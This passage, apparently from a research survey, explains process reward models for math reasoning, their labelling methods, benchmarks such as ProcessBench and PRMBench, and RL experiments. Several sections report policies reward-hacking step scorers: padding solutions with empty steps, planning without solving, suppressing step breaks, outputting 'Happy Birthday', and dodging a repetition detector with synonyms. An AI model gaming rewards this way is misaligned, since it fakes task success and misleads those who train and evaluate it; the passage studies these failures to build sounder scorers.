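Training on Q^μ favours going right and loses a third of the available reward. The sum counts what μ would earn later as part of the first move, and then counts the second move again. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that avoiding this in general requires every action with the highest total of present and future step rewards to also be best by outcome. A tie for the highest total can break this condition if one of the tied actions leads to a worse outcome.

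### Correct, promising or making progress

PRMs differ in what they are trained to predict, which is easy to miss because a single score per step can mean several things. Suppose a policy has a 0.3 chance of solving a problem. Its first step is a useful substitution that raises the chance to 0.6. The second restates the result and leaves the chance at 0.6. The third contains a sign error and lowers the chance only to 0.2, because the policy sometimes corrects such errors.

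| Step | Correct? | Promise: chance afterwards | Progress: change in chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, useful | 1 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| 2, idle | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3, faulty | 0 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Sum | 2 | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| Sum without step 2 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.1 |

The idle step gets full marks when steps are scored for correctness, and the same 0.6 as the useful step when they are scored for promise. It gets 0 when they are scored for progress, so of the three, only a sum of progress scores doesn't reward padding. However, a careful check that finds no mistake may also score 0 for progress.

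Whether a step is correct does not determine how it affects the policy's chance of success. An error that the policy reliably catches hardly lowers that chance, and a correct step may not raise it, as the earlier tests with sound openings suggested.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, object to labels based on sampled continuations because such labels reflect what happens after a step and can hide where the error is. They define an opening as correct if it contains no error, so a single mistake makes every opening that includes it incorrect. Their scorer learns this target from final answers alone. It estimates the probability that each opening contains an error. Training averages these estimates, giving more weight to the highest, and compares the result with whether the final answer was wrong. Using only the highest estimate failed because the scorer learned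 to judge only the last opening, which is the whole solution, and so became an ORM.

The paper proves that, with the right weighting and unlimited data, the true labels are the unique best solution. One condition is that error-free openings appear in failed attempts at most M times as often as in successful ones, for some fixed M. Equivalently, every error-free opening must lead to success with probability at least 1/(1 + M). Outcomes can then reveal which steps are correct only if the policy has some chance of success after correct steps, which rules out problems it never solves. The method also assumes that a correct answer means every step was correct.

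### Progress measured by another policy

Promise and progress also depend on which policy continues the solution. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that it should be a different policy from the one being trained. Earlier PRMs trained on sampled continuations had improved reinforcement learning by only 1–2% over ORMs. Their alternative, a process advantage verifier (PAV), predicts A^μ, the progress a step makes for a separate policy μ, called the prover.

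The training objective adds the prover's advantages to the outcome reward:

E[R] + α · Σ E[ A^μ(s, a) ]

The sum runs over steps, and α sets the weight of the added term. The situations s come from the previous version of the policy, so the update treats them as given. As a result, each step gets credit only for its own progress, and the multiplier in the policy-gradient update is

Ψ = Q^π(s, a) + α · A^μ(s, a)

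The prover's part is a truncated return, so it can change what the policy learns on average. The theorem on advantages covers only the full sum, so it doesn't rule this out. Suppose α is 1. One step leaves the policy with a 0.5 chance of success and doesn't affect the prover's chance. Another leaves the policy with a 0.4 chance but raises the prover's by 0.3. The second step scores higher under the update, 0.7 to 0.5. Favoring it helps if the policy can learn to continue as the prover does, and hurts otherwise.

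If the prover is the policy itself, A^π equals Q^π minus a baseline, so the average update is 1 + α times the update from outcomes alone. Estimating these advantages by resampling can still reduce noise. If the policy never solves a problem, both the outcome term and the advantage term are 0, but a different prover that sometimes solves it provides a signal that the answer check cannot.

A prover's advantages are close to 0 if it is so weak that it almost always fails, or so strong that it almost always succeeds, wherever it starts in a solution. Setlur and colleagues made provers of different strengths by sampling K solutions from the policy and keeping the best. If the policy succeeds with probability q and the selection is perfect, such a prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. The table applies this formula to a hard problem and to the two informative steps of the earlier example.

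| Change in the policy's chance | Progress, K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 → 0.03 | +0.02 | +0.08 | +0.35 |
| 0.30 → 0.60 | +0.30 | +0.21 | 0.00 |
| 0.60 → 0.20 | −0.40 | −0.38 | 0.00 |

Best-of-32 is a good prover for the hard problem but useless for the easier one, so no single prover strength suits a mixed set of problems.

In Setlur and colleagues' theorem, the guaranteed improvement from one small policy update grows with the variance of the prover's advantage, A^μ, across the steps that the policy might take, and shrinks if the prover and the policy rank those steps in opposite ways. A prover can therefore be weaker than the policy and still help, provided it distinguishes between the policy's steps. The theorem assumes exact advantages and a policy stored as a table. It also concerns the speed of improvement, so it can favour some provers even though Jia, Rakhlin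 and Xie found that any policy's advantages preserve the goal.

A toy experiment with nearly exact advantages supported this account. The policy had to write a ten-token sequence containing a hidden pattern, and it earned a reward only for the complete pattern. With a moderately strong prover, the policy reached 100% accuracy in 350 updates, while training on outcomes alone was ineffective. Provers that were too weak or too strong did not help in this way.

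### Gains in search and in training

The main experiments used Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on MATH, a set of competition problems. To train a PAV, Setlur and colleagues sampled solutions from the prover and then several continuations from each opening. Sampling more solutions worked better when the sampling budget was small, and sampling more continuations worked better when it was larger.

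They first tested PAVs in beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps those with the best scores. Ranking by promise alone can favour a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 over one that raises it by 0.20, if the first step started from a better position. Adding progress to the score corrects for this. Search with PAVs was 8–10% more accurate than best-of-N with an ORM. For the 9-billion-parameter model, using the PAV score only to rank complete solutions gained about 4% over the ORM, so part of the benefit came from better ranking rather than from guiding the search.

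The paper gives two figures for the computation saved. Its abstract reports a factor of 1.5 to 5 over ORMs, while its results section reports 10 for the two smaller models and 5 for the largest. In the results section, the baseline is the computation needed to match the best of 128 solutions chosen by an ORM. Provers that kept the best of 4 worked better than those that kept the best of 2 or 32. When the three models served as provers for one another, the 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover for the 27-billion-parameter model than the larger model was for itself.

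The reinforcement learning experiments used the two smaller models and compared PAVs with training on outcomes alone. PAVs improved test accuracy by more than 7% and matched the accuracy of the outcome-only runs in about a sixth of the training iterations, not counting the continuations needed to build the PAV. With up to 128 tries at each problem, the PAV-trained 2-billion-parameter model solved over 7% more than the outcome-trained one, which from 64 tries onwards did worse than the model before reinforcement learning. With beam search, PAV-trained models also solved many more of the problems that the original model had failed in 256 attempts.

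When the reward was instead Q^μ from a strong prover, the policy learned to rephrase the question and never solved it, as one would expect from the idle step in the earlier example.

The best prover for both models was the fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model, which fell behind the policies within a few updates but remained useful. Setlur and colleagues kept the provers fixed during training, and they describe choosing a good prover for a changing policy as an open problem. They also note that errors in the learned PAV limit the method's performance.

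## How accurately step scorers judge reasoning

How much a PRM can help depends on how often it misjudges a step. Researchers usually measure this by comparing its scores with expert labels, or by using the scores to choose among finished solutions and counting how many of the chosen ones have the right answer. Neither method requires training a policy on the scores.

### The first comparisons

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind compared the two kinds of feedback using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They measured two error rates. The final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. The reasoning error is the share of right-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step, which people estimated by reading 200 such solutions per model.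 One such solution had the right number of face masks, 12, but stated that "there are 2 days in a day".

Their ORM was trained on 96 solutions per problem to predict, after every step, whether the final answer would be right. Their PRM was trained on 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake. Because this was so little data, they started the PRM's training from the finished ORM.

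For each test problem, a model fine-tuned on human-written solutions generated 96 attempts. Majority voting picks the most common answer. Voting with the scorers instead weighted each attempt's vote by its score.

| Method of choosing | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from having a scorer of either kind. The ORM and the PRM differed in reasoning error by about two solutions in 200, which is less than the disagreement among raters. Uesato and colleagues found that the ORM's predictions matched people's step labels 85% of the time but its own training labels only 77% of the time, which likely explains the similarity. They suggest that a model can recognize a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer, and warn that this may not hold outside mathematics,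 where bad steps may lead to good outcomes more often.

The same study trained models by repeatedly generating solutions, selecting some and fine-tuning on them. It started from a model that had seen only five worked examples. Selection by the answer check gave a final-answer error of 16.6% and a reasoning error of 12.4%, while selection by the ORM gave 13.8% and 5.5%. In both cases, an ORM also chose the final answers. Training on the answer check alone left flawed reasoning in many more of the solutions with correct answers, but selection by the ORM removed most of these flaws without step labels from people.

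Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a much larger advantage for step labels. The OpenAI team used models based on GPT-4, harder problems from MATH and far more human feedback. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked each step up to the first mistake as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. To get more from each label, the team mostly chose solutions that reached a wrong answer but that their current PRM rated highly. In a smaller simulation, this made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

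The main test was best-of-N on 500 held-out MATH problems, with N up to 1,860 solutions per problem. Each solution's score was the product of the PRM's estimated probabilities that each step was correct. Choosing the highest-scoring solution solved 78.2% of the problems. The ORM did only slightly better than majority voting, while the PRM clearly beat both, and its lead grew with N. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the PRM reached 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

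We can't tell from these figures how much the step labels contributed, because the two scorers learned from different solutions. The ORM's training set was about ten times as large but consisted of random samples. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment that used the large PRM in place of human labellers. They trained small scorers on identical solutions with three kinds of label: a label for each step up to the first error, the large PRM's single verdict on the whole solution, and the result of the answer check. Step labels produced the best scorer at every dataset size, and whole-solution verdicts produced a better scorer than the answer check.

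It is debatable which of the last two is the fair baseline. The answer check accepts solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and the large PRM's verdict rejects many of them. Lightman and colleagues prefer the verdict as a baseline because they think MATH makes such lucky solutions unusually common. Step labels improve on that baseline by showing where the error is. But a developer training on checkable problems already has the answer check, so the larger gap, between step labels and the answer check, is closer to what a PRM would add in practice. That gap combines the benefits of locating errors and rejecting lucky solutions, and a good judge of whole solutions could provide the second without scoring any steps.

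Both studies used models that are now several generations old, and Lightman and colleagues did no reinforcement learning. Their result still made PRMs a popular research subject, and it left later researchers to find cheaper ways to get step labels.

### Where step labels come from

People give the most reliable labels, but they are slow and don't always agree. Uesato and colleagues threw out about 20% of their labelled solutions because the problems were ambiguous or the annotators disagreed too often with others.

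Monte Carlo labelling instead samples several completions from a step and counts how many reach the known answer. Math-Shepherd, a widely used method and dataset, does this for every step. According to Jia and colleagues' paper on learning from the weakest link, OmegaPRM uses a tree search to decide which partial solutions to sample from, and it keeps graded scores rather than the yes-or-no labels Math-Shepherd gives each step.

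The third option is to prompt a general language model to read the solution and mark each step. This takes only a few runs and doesn't require a known answer, but the labels include the judging model's mistakes.

A common Monte Carlo rule marks a step as correct if any of eight completions reaches the right answer. Suppose a step is wrong, but the model corrects the error in 20% of completions. All eight completions fail with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so the rule marks the wrong step as correct about 83% of the time. A stricter rule, requiring at least four successes in eight, would nearly always reject this step, but it would also reject correct steps on hard problems.

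| Step | Success rate of completions | Marked correct if 1 of 8 succeeds | Marked correct if 4 of 8 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, sometimes repaired | 20% | 83% | 6% |
| Correct, hard problem | 30% | 94% | 19% |
| Correct, very hard problem | 5% | 34% | under 0.1% |

More completions would not fix this, because Monte Carlo labels measure a step's chance of leading to a right answer, not whether the step is correct. A large sample estimates that chance precisely, but the chance is 20% for one wrong step and 5% for one correct step, so no threshold can sort them properly. With 32 completions, the one-success rule would pass the wrong step 99.9% of the time.

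While building scorers at Alibaba, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested the possible thresholds on three million solutions and reported the results in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. The one-success rule worked best, and each stricter threshold made the scorer worse. This result fits the table if wrongly rejecting correct steps on hard problems harms the scorer more than accepting errors that are later repaired.

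### ProcessBench and the limits of best-of-N

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), another Alibaba team with several of the same members, built *ProcessBench* to test step judgements directly. It contains 3,400 solutions that twelve open models wrote to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two Olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. A scorer has to find the first wrong step or report that there is none. Later steps don't count, because it is often unclear whether a valid deduction from a false premise is correct.

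Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics wrote the labels with the help of reference solutions. The benchmark includes a solution only if three of at most five experts agreed. This rule removed about 30% of the solutions, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that these may include especially hard cases.

The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the accuracy on solutions with an error and b is the accuracy on solutions without one. The formula penalizes scorers that approve nearly everything. One scorer trained on Math-Shepherd's labels recognized 95% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions but located only 4% of the errors, which gives an F1 of 7.7.

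Zhang and colleagues used this test to compare the three sources of labels. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from each source. They also had the resulting scorers choose the best of eight solutions to each problem in seven problem sets.

| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
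| Judging model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The two tests rank the scorers in opposite orders. The differences in best-of-8 accuracy are small, and none of the three scorers beat majority voting, at 66.2%. The differences on ProcessBench are large and depend on how hard the problems are. On GSM8K, the Monte Carlo scorer beat the one trained on human labels, 74.0 to 68.2. On Omni-MATH, it scored only 19.8 to the other's 44.3, and it reported errors in almost half of the solutions that had none. One would expect this if Monte Carlo labelling had marked many correct steps on hard problems as wrong.

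The tests disagree partly because some solutions contain a wrong step but still reach the right answer. Experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of the right-answer solutions that Zheng and colleagues collected for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. Best-of-N counts these solutions as successes, so a scorer gains nothing by correctly rejecting one, and may lose a point if the solution it prefers has a wrong answer.

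These are also the solutions on which a PRM could most clearly improve on an answer check, which accepts them despite their errors. When Zhang and colleagues tested scorers on these solutions alone, the open PRMs from other developers located less than 28% of the errors on average. The scorer trained on human labels located 38%, and Zhang and colleagues' own best model located 58%.

Some PRMs had in effect become ORMs. Zhang and colleagues found that four of the open PRMs they examined gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the final answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Because the product or minimum of step scores depends heavily on the lowest one, the final answer often decided the ranking. Their own 72-billion-parameter PRM and an ORM of the same size had nearly equal best-of-8 accuracy (69.3% and 68.9%) but scored 78.3 and 38.9 on ProcessBench.

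How step scores are combined also matters. If each score is the probability that one step is correct, multiplying them makes sense. A Monte Carlo score instead estimates the chance of success from that point onwards. Ten such scores of 0.5 therefore describe a solution with an even chance of success, but their product is about 0.001. Zhang and colleagues found that using only the last score worked best for scorers trained on Monte Carlo labels, while products or minimums worked better for other scorers.

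To reduce label noise, they kept a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and a judging model agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the solutions passed, and a scorer trained on these did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. The final 7-billion-parameter scorer, trained on labels filtered this way, reached an F1 of 73.5. The judging model, though ten times larger, scored only 61.2 when prompted to find the errors directly.

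### PRMBench and the scores of 2026

ProcessBench treats all errors alike. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, wanted to know which kinds scorers miss. They had GPT-4o insert faults into correct solutions from PRM800K, producing 6,216 problems with about 83,000 step labels. The benchmark has nine categories in three groups:

- simplicity, which covers redundant steps and circular arguments
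- soundness, which covers false statements, contradictions, rules applied where they don't hold, and confident errors
- sensitivity, which covers missing conditions, subtly altered statements, and consistency across several correct solutions to one problem

Human reviewers checked a tenth of the altered solutions and judged more than 92% of the changes valid. The overall score averages one measure for wrong steps and one for correct steps. People scored 83.8, and the best of 25 models, a version of Gemini 2 prompted as a judge, scored 68.8.

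Redundancy was among the hardest categories for PRMs. Zhang and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter scorer scored 50.4 on it, while people scored 80.2. About 13% of the steps in that category are redundant, so a PRM that approved every step would get roughly 46. On this evidence, even a strong PRM barely identifies redundant steps as faults.

The same scorer achieved 68.2 on PRMBench, the highest result for a PRM in the launch tests. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, June 2026) reported 68.0 for PRISM, a scorer with 7 billion parameters, and 65.5 for its baseline, the Qwen scorer. But PRISM was trained on PRM800K, the dataset from which Song and colleagues built the benchmark. Because of this overlap, *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes scorers trained on PRM800K from its PRMBench comparison.

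Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, Zhang and colleagues' model from January 2025, has the best overall ProcessBench result among the dedicated scorers compared in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026). The new scorer introduced in that paper beats it on the MATH problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's published overall scores are 73.5 and 78.3 for its two sizes. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model prompted to look for errors, had already scored 87.9 in 2024. These comparisons cover selected models, so they don't establish the highest score of 2026, and newer general models may well do better than o1-mini.

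Much of the work in 2026 has aimed at labels that take less effort to produce. With Jia and colleagues' method, which learns from final answers alone, a 7-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 40.2, compared with 27.8 for Math-Shepherd's labelling method and 30.8 for OmegaPRM's. Jia and colleagues concede that their scorers still fall short of those trained on human labels. The method in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) favours steps that move a model towards the known answer, and its labels also gave better results on ProcessBench than Monte Carlo labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a scorer that was trained without step labels and beat a prompted judge by 8 to 14 F1 points. Locating errors was harder than recognizing correct solutions, as in most of these tests.

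Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists newer benchmarks for reasoning about images and for agents that browse websites, where it is often harder to write a check for the answer.

### Scorers that write a critique

An ordinary PRM reads a step and immediately outputs a number. A generative PRM, such as GenPRM or ThinkPRM, first writes out an analysis of the step and then gives a verdict, such as "correct" or "incorrect". This takes more computation per judgement but lets the scorer redo a calculation or test a claim. The launch results of ProcessBench suggested that this would help. QwQ-32B-Preview, a general model that reasons at length before answering, scored 71.5, while the best PRM in that test scored 56.5.

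Agrawal and colleagues compiled results on PRMBench that show how differently these scorers err.

| Scorer | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% | 65.5 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% | 64.3 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 82.9% | 58.2% | 66.8 |

Both generative scorers catch many more errors than the ordinary PRM, but GenPRM does so by rejecting steps so readily that it also rejects almost half of the correct ones. That would make it unreliable for deciding which parts of a solution deserve credit. ThinkPRM better balances catching errors with accepting correct steps, although its overall score is slightly below the ordinary PRM's. Writing a critique evidently isn't enough to make a scorer accurate, and an overall score may not show which kind of mistake a scorer makes.

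### Too much credit for wrong steps

The ordinary PRM in the table accepts 69% of wrong steps. Agrawal and colleagues trace this partly to the training data. In PRM800K, 73% of step labels are positive even though only 14% of solutions are correct throughout, because a failed solution usually contains many sound steps. Standard training treats each step separately, so a PRM can do well on such data by approving most plausible-looking steps.

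PRISM learns from pairs instead. Each pair has the same opening and two possible next steps, one right and one wrong, and the training loss is

−log σ( r(right) − r(wrong) )

where r is the score and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the right step's score rises above the wrong one's. PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. Agrawal and colleagues made many more, for a total of about 220,000, by taking a later step from the same solution and treating it as a wrong choice for the current position. Such a step is relevant and may even be true, but it comes too early. This makes for difficult examples, though it could also teach the scorer to penalize a solution that legitimately skips an obvious step.

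On PRMBench, PRISM accepted 47% of the wrong steps, compared with 69% for the old scorer. It also rejected 12.7% of the correct steps, compared with 4.3%. If one step in seven is wrong, which is close to the benchmark's proportion, PRISM catches about 32 more wrong steps in every 1,000 steps and rejects about 72 more correct ones. A stricter threshold on the old scorer would also catch more wrong steps and reject more correct ones, but Agrawal and colleagues found that PRISM offered a better tradeoff across thresholds.

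They argue that the exchange is worthwhile because wrongly accepted solutions do more harm. Suppose a scorer only accepts or rejects whole solutions, and best-of-N picks at random among those accepted. If a share p of solutions is right and the scorer accepts a share α of the wrong ones, then as N grows the accuracy approaches

p / ( p + (1 − p)α )

With p = 0.25 and α = 0.10, this limit is 77%, however many solutions the policy generates. With a scorer that never accepts a wrong solution, accuracy approaches 100% even if the scorer rejects many right ones.

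But real scorers make both mistakes, and wrongly rejecting right solutions also lowers the limit. If the scorer in the example also rejects 30% of the right solutions, p in the formula becomes 0.25 × 0.70 wherever it stands for right solutions, and the limit falls to 70%. The limit depends on the share of accepted solutions that are right. For individual steps on PRMBench, PRISM raised the share of accepted steps that are right from 89.4% to 91.9%, a much smaller change than the fall in wrongly accepted steps suggests.

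In search, PRISM improved accuracy by up to 33% in best-of-N and up to 22% when it guided the solution step by step. Agrawal and colleagues also trained a small policy with GRPO on each scorer. The PRISM-trained policy solved 42.5% of GSM8K and the other policy solved 31.2%, but the PRISM-trained policy did slightly worse on two of the six test sets.

### Ranking ordinary solutions and maximizing a score

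These tests all measure how well a scorer judges solutions that existing models wrote, or altered versions of those solutions. A policy trained on the score will move towards whatever the scorer rates highest, which may be something those models almost never write.

Suppose a scorer gives ordinary solutions 0.6 but wrongly gives 1.0 to a kind of empty text that the original model produces once in a million attempts. The 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench would almost certainly not include any, so the flaw would not affect the benchmark score. Best-of-N would seldom reveal it either, because choosing the best of N solutions can make any given text at most N times as likely. With N = 8, the empty text would be chosen at most eight times in a million, and even with Lightman and colleagues' 1,860 solutions, fewer than one time in 500.

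Training has no such limit. Agrawal and colleagues use a standard result for a policy that maximizes a score r minus a drift penalty of strength β. The best such policy gives each text a probability proportional to

π₀ · exp(r / β)

where π₀ is its probability under the starting model. In the example, the empty text has an advantage of 0.4 in score. If β is 0.1, the factor exp(0.4/0.1) is about 55, and the text remains rare, at about one attempt in 18,000. If β is 0.02, the factor is about 485 million, and the text makes up 99.8% of the policy's output. The scorer is the same in both cases and would get the same benchmark results.

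Lightman and colleagues partly addressed this problem by having people label wrong solutions that their PRM rated highly. But they searched only among samples from a fixed model, so they could find only mistakes that this model already made fairly often. To find rarer mistakes, researchers have to train a policy to get high scores from the scorer and then check its solutions another way.

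## Experiments in which step scores rose and accuracy did not

Gao and colleagues devised their Delta rule after a training run failed badly. They were using proximal policy optimization (PPO) to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general model, to solve mathematics problems. PPO trains a second network to predict the baseline and limits how far each update can move the policy. A right answer added 5 to the reward, and each step added its PRM score, which was at most 1. The PRM was trained on Monte Carlo labels based on the one-success rule.

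The table shows accuracy on the MATH test set. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. An epoch is one pass through the training problems.

| Reward during training | Greedy | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Answer check | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Answer check + ORM | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| Answer check + raw PRM scores, epoch 1 | 11.16% | 14.68% |
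| Answer check + normalized PRM scores, epoch 2 | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| Answer check + normalized PRM scores, epoch 5 | 12.36% | 12.84% |
| Answer check + Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Answer check + Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Answer check + Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

With raw process reward model (PRM) scores, the policy ended up solving less than half as many problems as it had before training. Normalizing the scores only delayed the decline. The outcome reward model (ORM) made no difference, and Gao and colleagues suggest that its prediction was redundant because the answer check was already available.

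### Paid by the step

One solution from the failed run shows that the policy had learned to collect reward for steps that contain no mathematics. The problem was to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The solution opens with "Understand pattern", which the PRM scored at 0.98, and continues with "Find known numbers" (0.97), "Establish formula" (0.96), "Plug numbers into formula" (0.94) and "Solve" (0.93). Later steps are a single emoji (0.20) or a single word, such as "ready" (0.12) or "nothing" (0.13). The return for the whole solution was 146.42, to which a correct answer would have added only 5. Since no step can add more than 1, the solution must have had more than 140 steps.

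The PRM's high scores for the opening steps are mistaken but understandable. "Solve" contains no error and barely changes the policy's chance of success, so Monte Carlo labels would usually mark it correct. The scores near the end are low, and the 0.13 for "nothing" is roughly right, but it is still above zero. Adding up the scores therefore rewards even the steps that the PRM rates as nearly worthless.

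Gao and colleagues checked this by padding a finished solution with nonsense steps such as "Step done", copies of a middle step, or copies of the last sentence. Under raw PRM scores, the first two kinds of padding raised the return far above that of the original. Subtracting a penalty for each step did not prevent this. Dividing the scores by the number of steps worked better, but a solution padded with enough copies of its last sentence still scored higher than the original.

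Their Clip rule removes the payment for good steps altogether. If p is the PRM's score for a step and η is a threshold, the step's reward becomes

r = min(p − η, 0)

With a threshold of 0.9, all five opening steps in the example would receive 0, and "nothing" would receive -0.77. No step can receive more than 0, so padding a solution never raises its total step reward. But Clip makes short solutions safer, because each additional step risks a penalty.

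Clip also reduces Delta's tendency to favour a high-scoring filler step over a more useful one. If both steps score above the threshold, both get 0, so only their effect on the answer counts. Gao and colleagues got their best result with greedy decoding by applying Clip and then Delta.

That result is 0.86 points above the answer check alone, or 43 more problems out of 5,000, whereas the raw scores had lowered accuracy by 19.42 points. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on five more Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Across all six, the change in greedy accuracy ranged from −0.42 to +0.86 points. Sampled accuracy improved every time, by 0.41 to 1.84 points. The share of problems that a model solved at least once in 16 attempts changed by only −0.18 to +0.44 points. The corrected step scores seem to have made the policies a little more consistent without letting them solve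 many new problems.

### From the sum to the minimum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, attribute the problem to summing step scores. Developers usually add up the scores in training, but in best-of-N they commonly rank a solution by its lowest step score, because one bad step can ruin it. The same PRM therefore serves two different goals, and only the sum used in training rewards longer solutions.

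The main example is a model's attempt, during training, to rotate a complex number about a point. The first three steps set up the problem, and the other six work toward a solution but contain mistakes. This PRM gives bad steps negative scores. The table's two columns for the minimum show the results of applying the new rule to the same scores, first exactly and then in the softened form used in the training runs.

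| Step | PRM score | Return from the sum | Return from the minimum | Softened minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, set-up | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 2, set-up | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 3, set-up | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 4, solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 5, solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 6, solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 | −0.58 |
| 7, solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 | −0.58 |
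| 8, solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 9, solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.01 |

With the sum, the update makes the three set-up steps more likely and all six solving steps less likely, including steps 4 and 6, which the PRM scored well. The set-up steps alone would total 2.71, more than the 2.54 for the whole attempt, so the policy could raise its reward by stopping before the solving steps. It could raise it further by planning for longer, while every solving step risked a negative score.

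Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, makes the lowest score the reward for the whole attempt. If r₁ to r_n are the step scores and w is the worst step, the return from step t is

G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

Steps after the worst one get 0 because they cannot change the minimum. Steps before it share the blame because they led up to it. To implement this without rewriting the training program, PURE rescales each score before the program adds them up:

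r*_i = r_i · exp(−r_i / T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j / T)

The weights add up to 1, and lower scores get larger weights. As the temperature T approaches 0, the lowest-scoring step gets all the weight, and the sum of the rescaled scores from step t onwards becomes G_t. Cheng and colleagues set T to 0.1, which produces the last column of the table.

The minimum of the step scores stays within the range of a single score, so a hundred filler steps cannot raise it. But it assigns credit less precisely than the phrase "step reward" suggests. If a mistake in step 5 gets the lowest score, steps 1 to 4 receive the same return as step 5, much as they would if only the final answer were checked, and only the steps after it avoid that return.

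Using the minimum step score removes the policy's incentive to write more, but it creates a new incentive not to attempt the problem. An added step can lower the minimum but never raise it. The three set-up steps have a minimum of 0.75, so even a flawless continuation could not score higher.

### Three ways to collapse

Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on PRM800K. Its F1 on ProcessBench was 57.5, which was good for its time. They then trained three Qwen policies on about 8,000 MATH problems under three kinds of reward: an answer check alone, PRM scores alone, and PRM scores plus an answer check on 800 of the problems.

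With the sum, the runs on the larger mathematics model collapsed after 25 updates, with or without checked answers. By update 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. With the minimum and PRM scores alone, training was stable for more than 200 updates, and the best saved version averaged 49.3%. Around update 270, the PRM reward rose sharply while the share of right answers fell. This eventually happened in every run that relied on the PRM alone, but the run with 800 checked answers stayed stable.

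Cheng and colleagues sort the failures into three kinds.

- **Planning without solving.** Asked for the value of 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, a policy wrote seven steps under tidy headings, each describing an identity that one could use. It never did the calculation.
- **One giant step.** The program split solutions into steps at blank lines, and one version of the baseline subtracted the group's average step reward from every step. Suppose that average is 0.1 and two solutions each total 0.5. A two-step solution keeps 0.3, but a ten-step solution ends up at −0.5. The policy learned to write no blank lines, so the PRM had only one step to score. A baseline that did not depend on the number of steps fixed this.
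- **No solution at all.** The policy wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. This was the usual end of runs that used the PRM alone.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the last kind to the PRM scoring each step from only the text so far, so the score for a polite opening cannot reflect that nothing follows it. Taking the minimum step score makes the problem worse, because a response that ends after a harmless first line has no bad step. An answer check counters this because an empty solution never passes it.

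Checking answers did not always prevent collapse. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM scores, a run with 800 checked answers began to produce long, highly repetitive solutions at update 361 that still ended in the right answer. These solutions passed the answer check and the PRM did not penalize the repetition, so the updates reinforced it. Accuracy had collapsed by update 365. Marking repetitive solutions as wrong did not help much, because the policy then began repeating itself in near-synonyms, which the repetition detector missed.

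### A headline that rests on nine problems

The abstract of *Stop Summation* reports a best average of 53.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from the run that combined PRM scores with 800 checked answers. Training with the answer check alone reached 48.3%, and nearly all of the difference comes from one benchmark.

| Benchmark | Answer check alone | PRM + 800 checked answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
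| MATH-500 | 79.4% | 82.6% | +3.2 |
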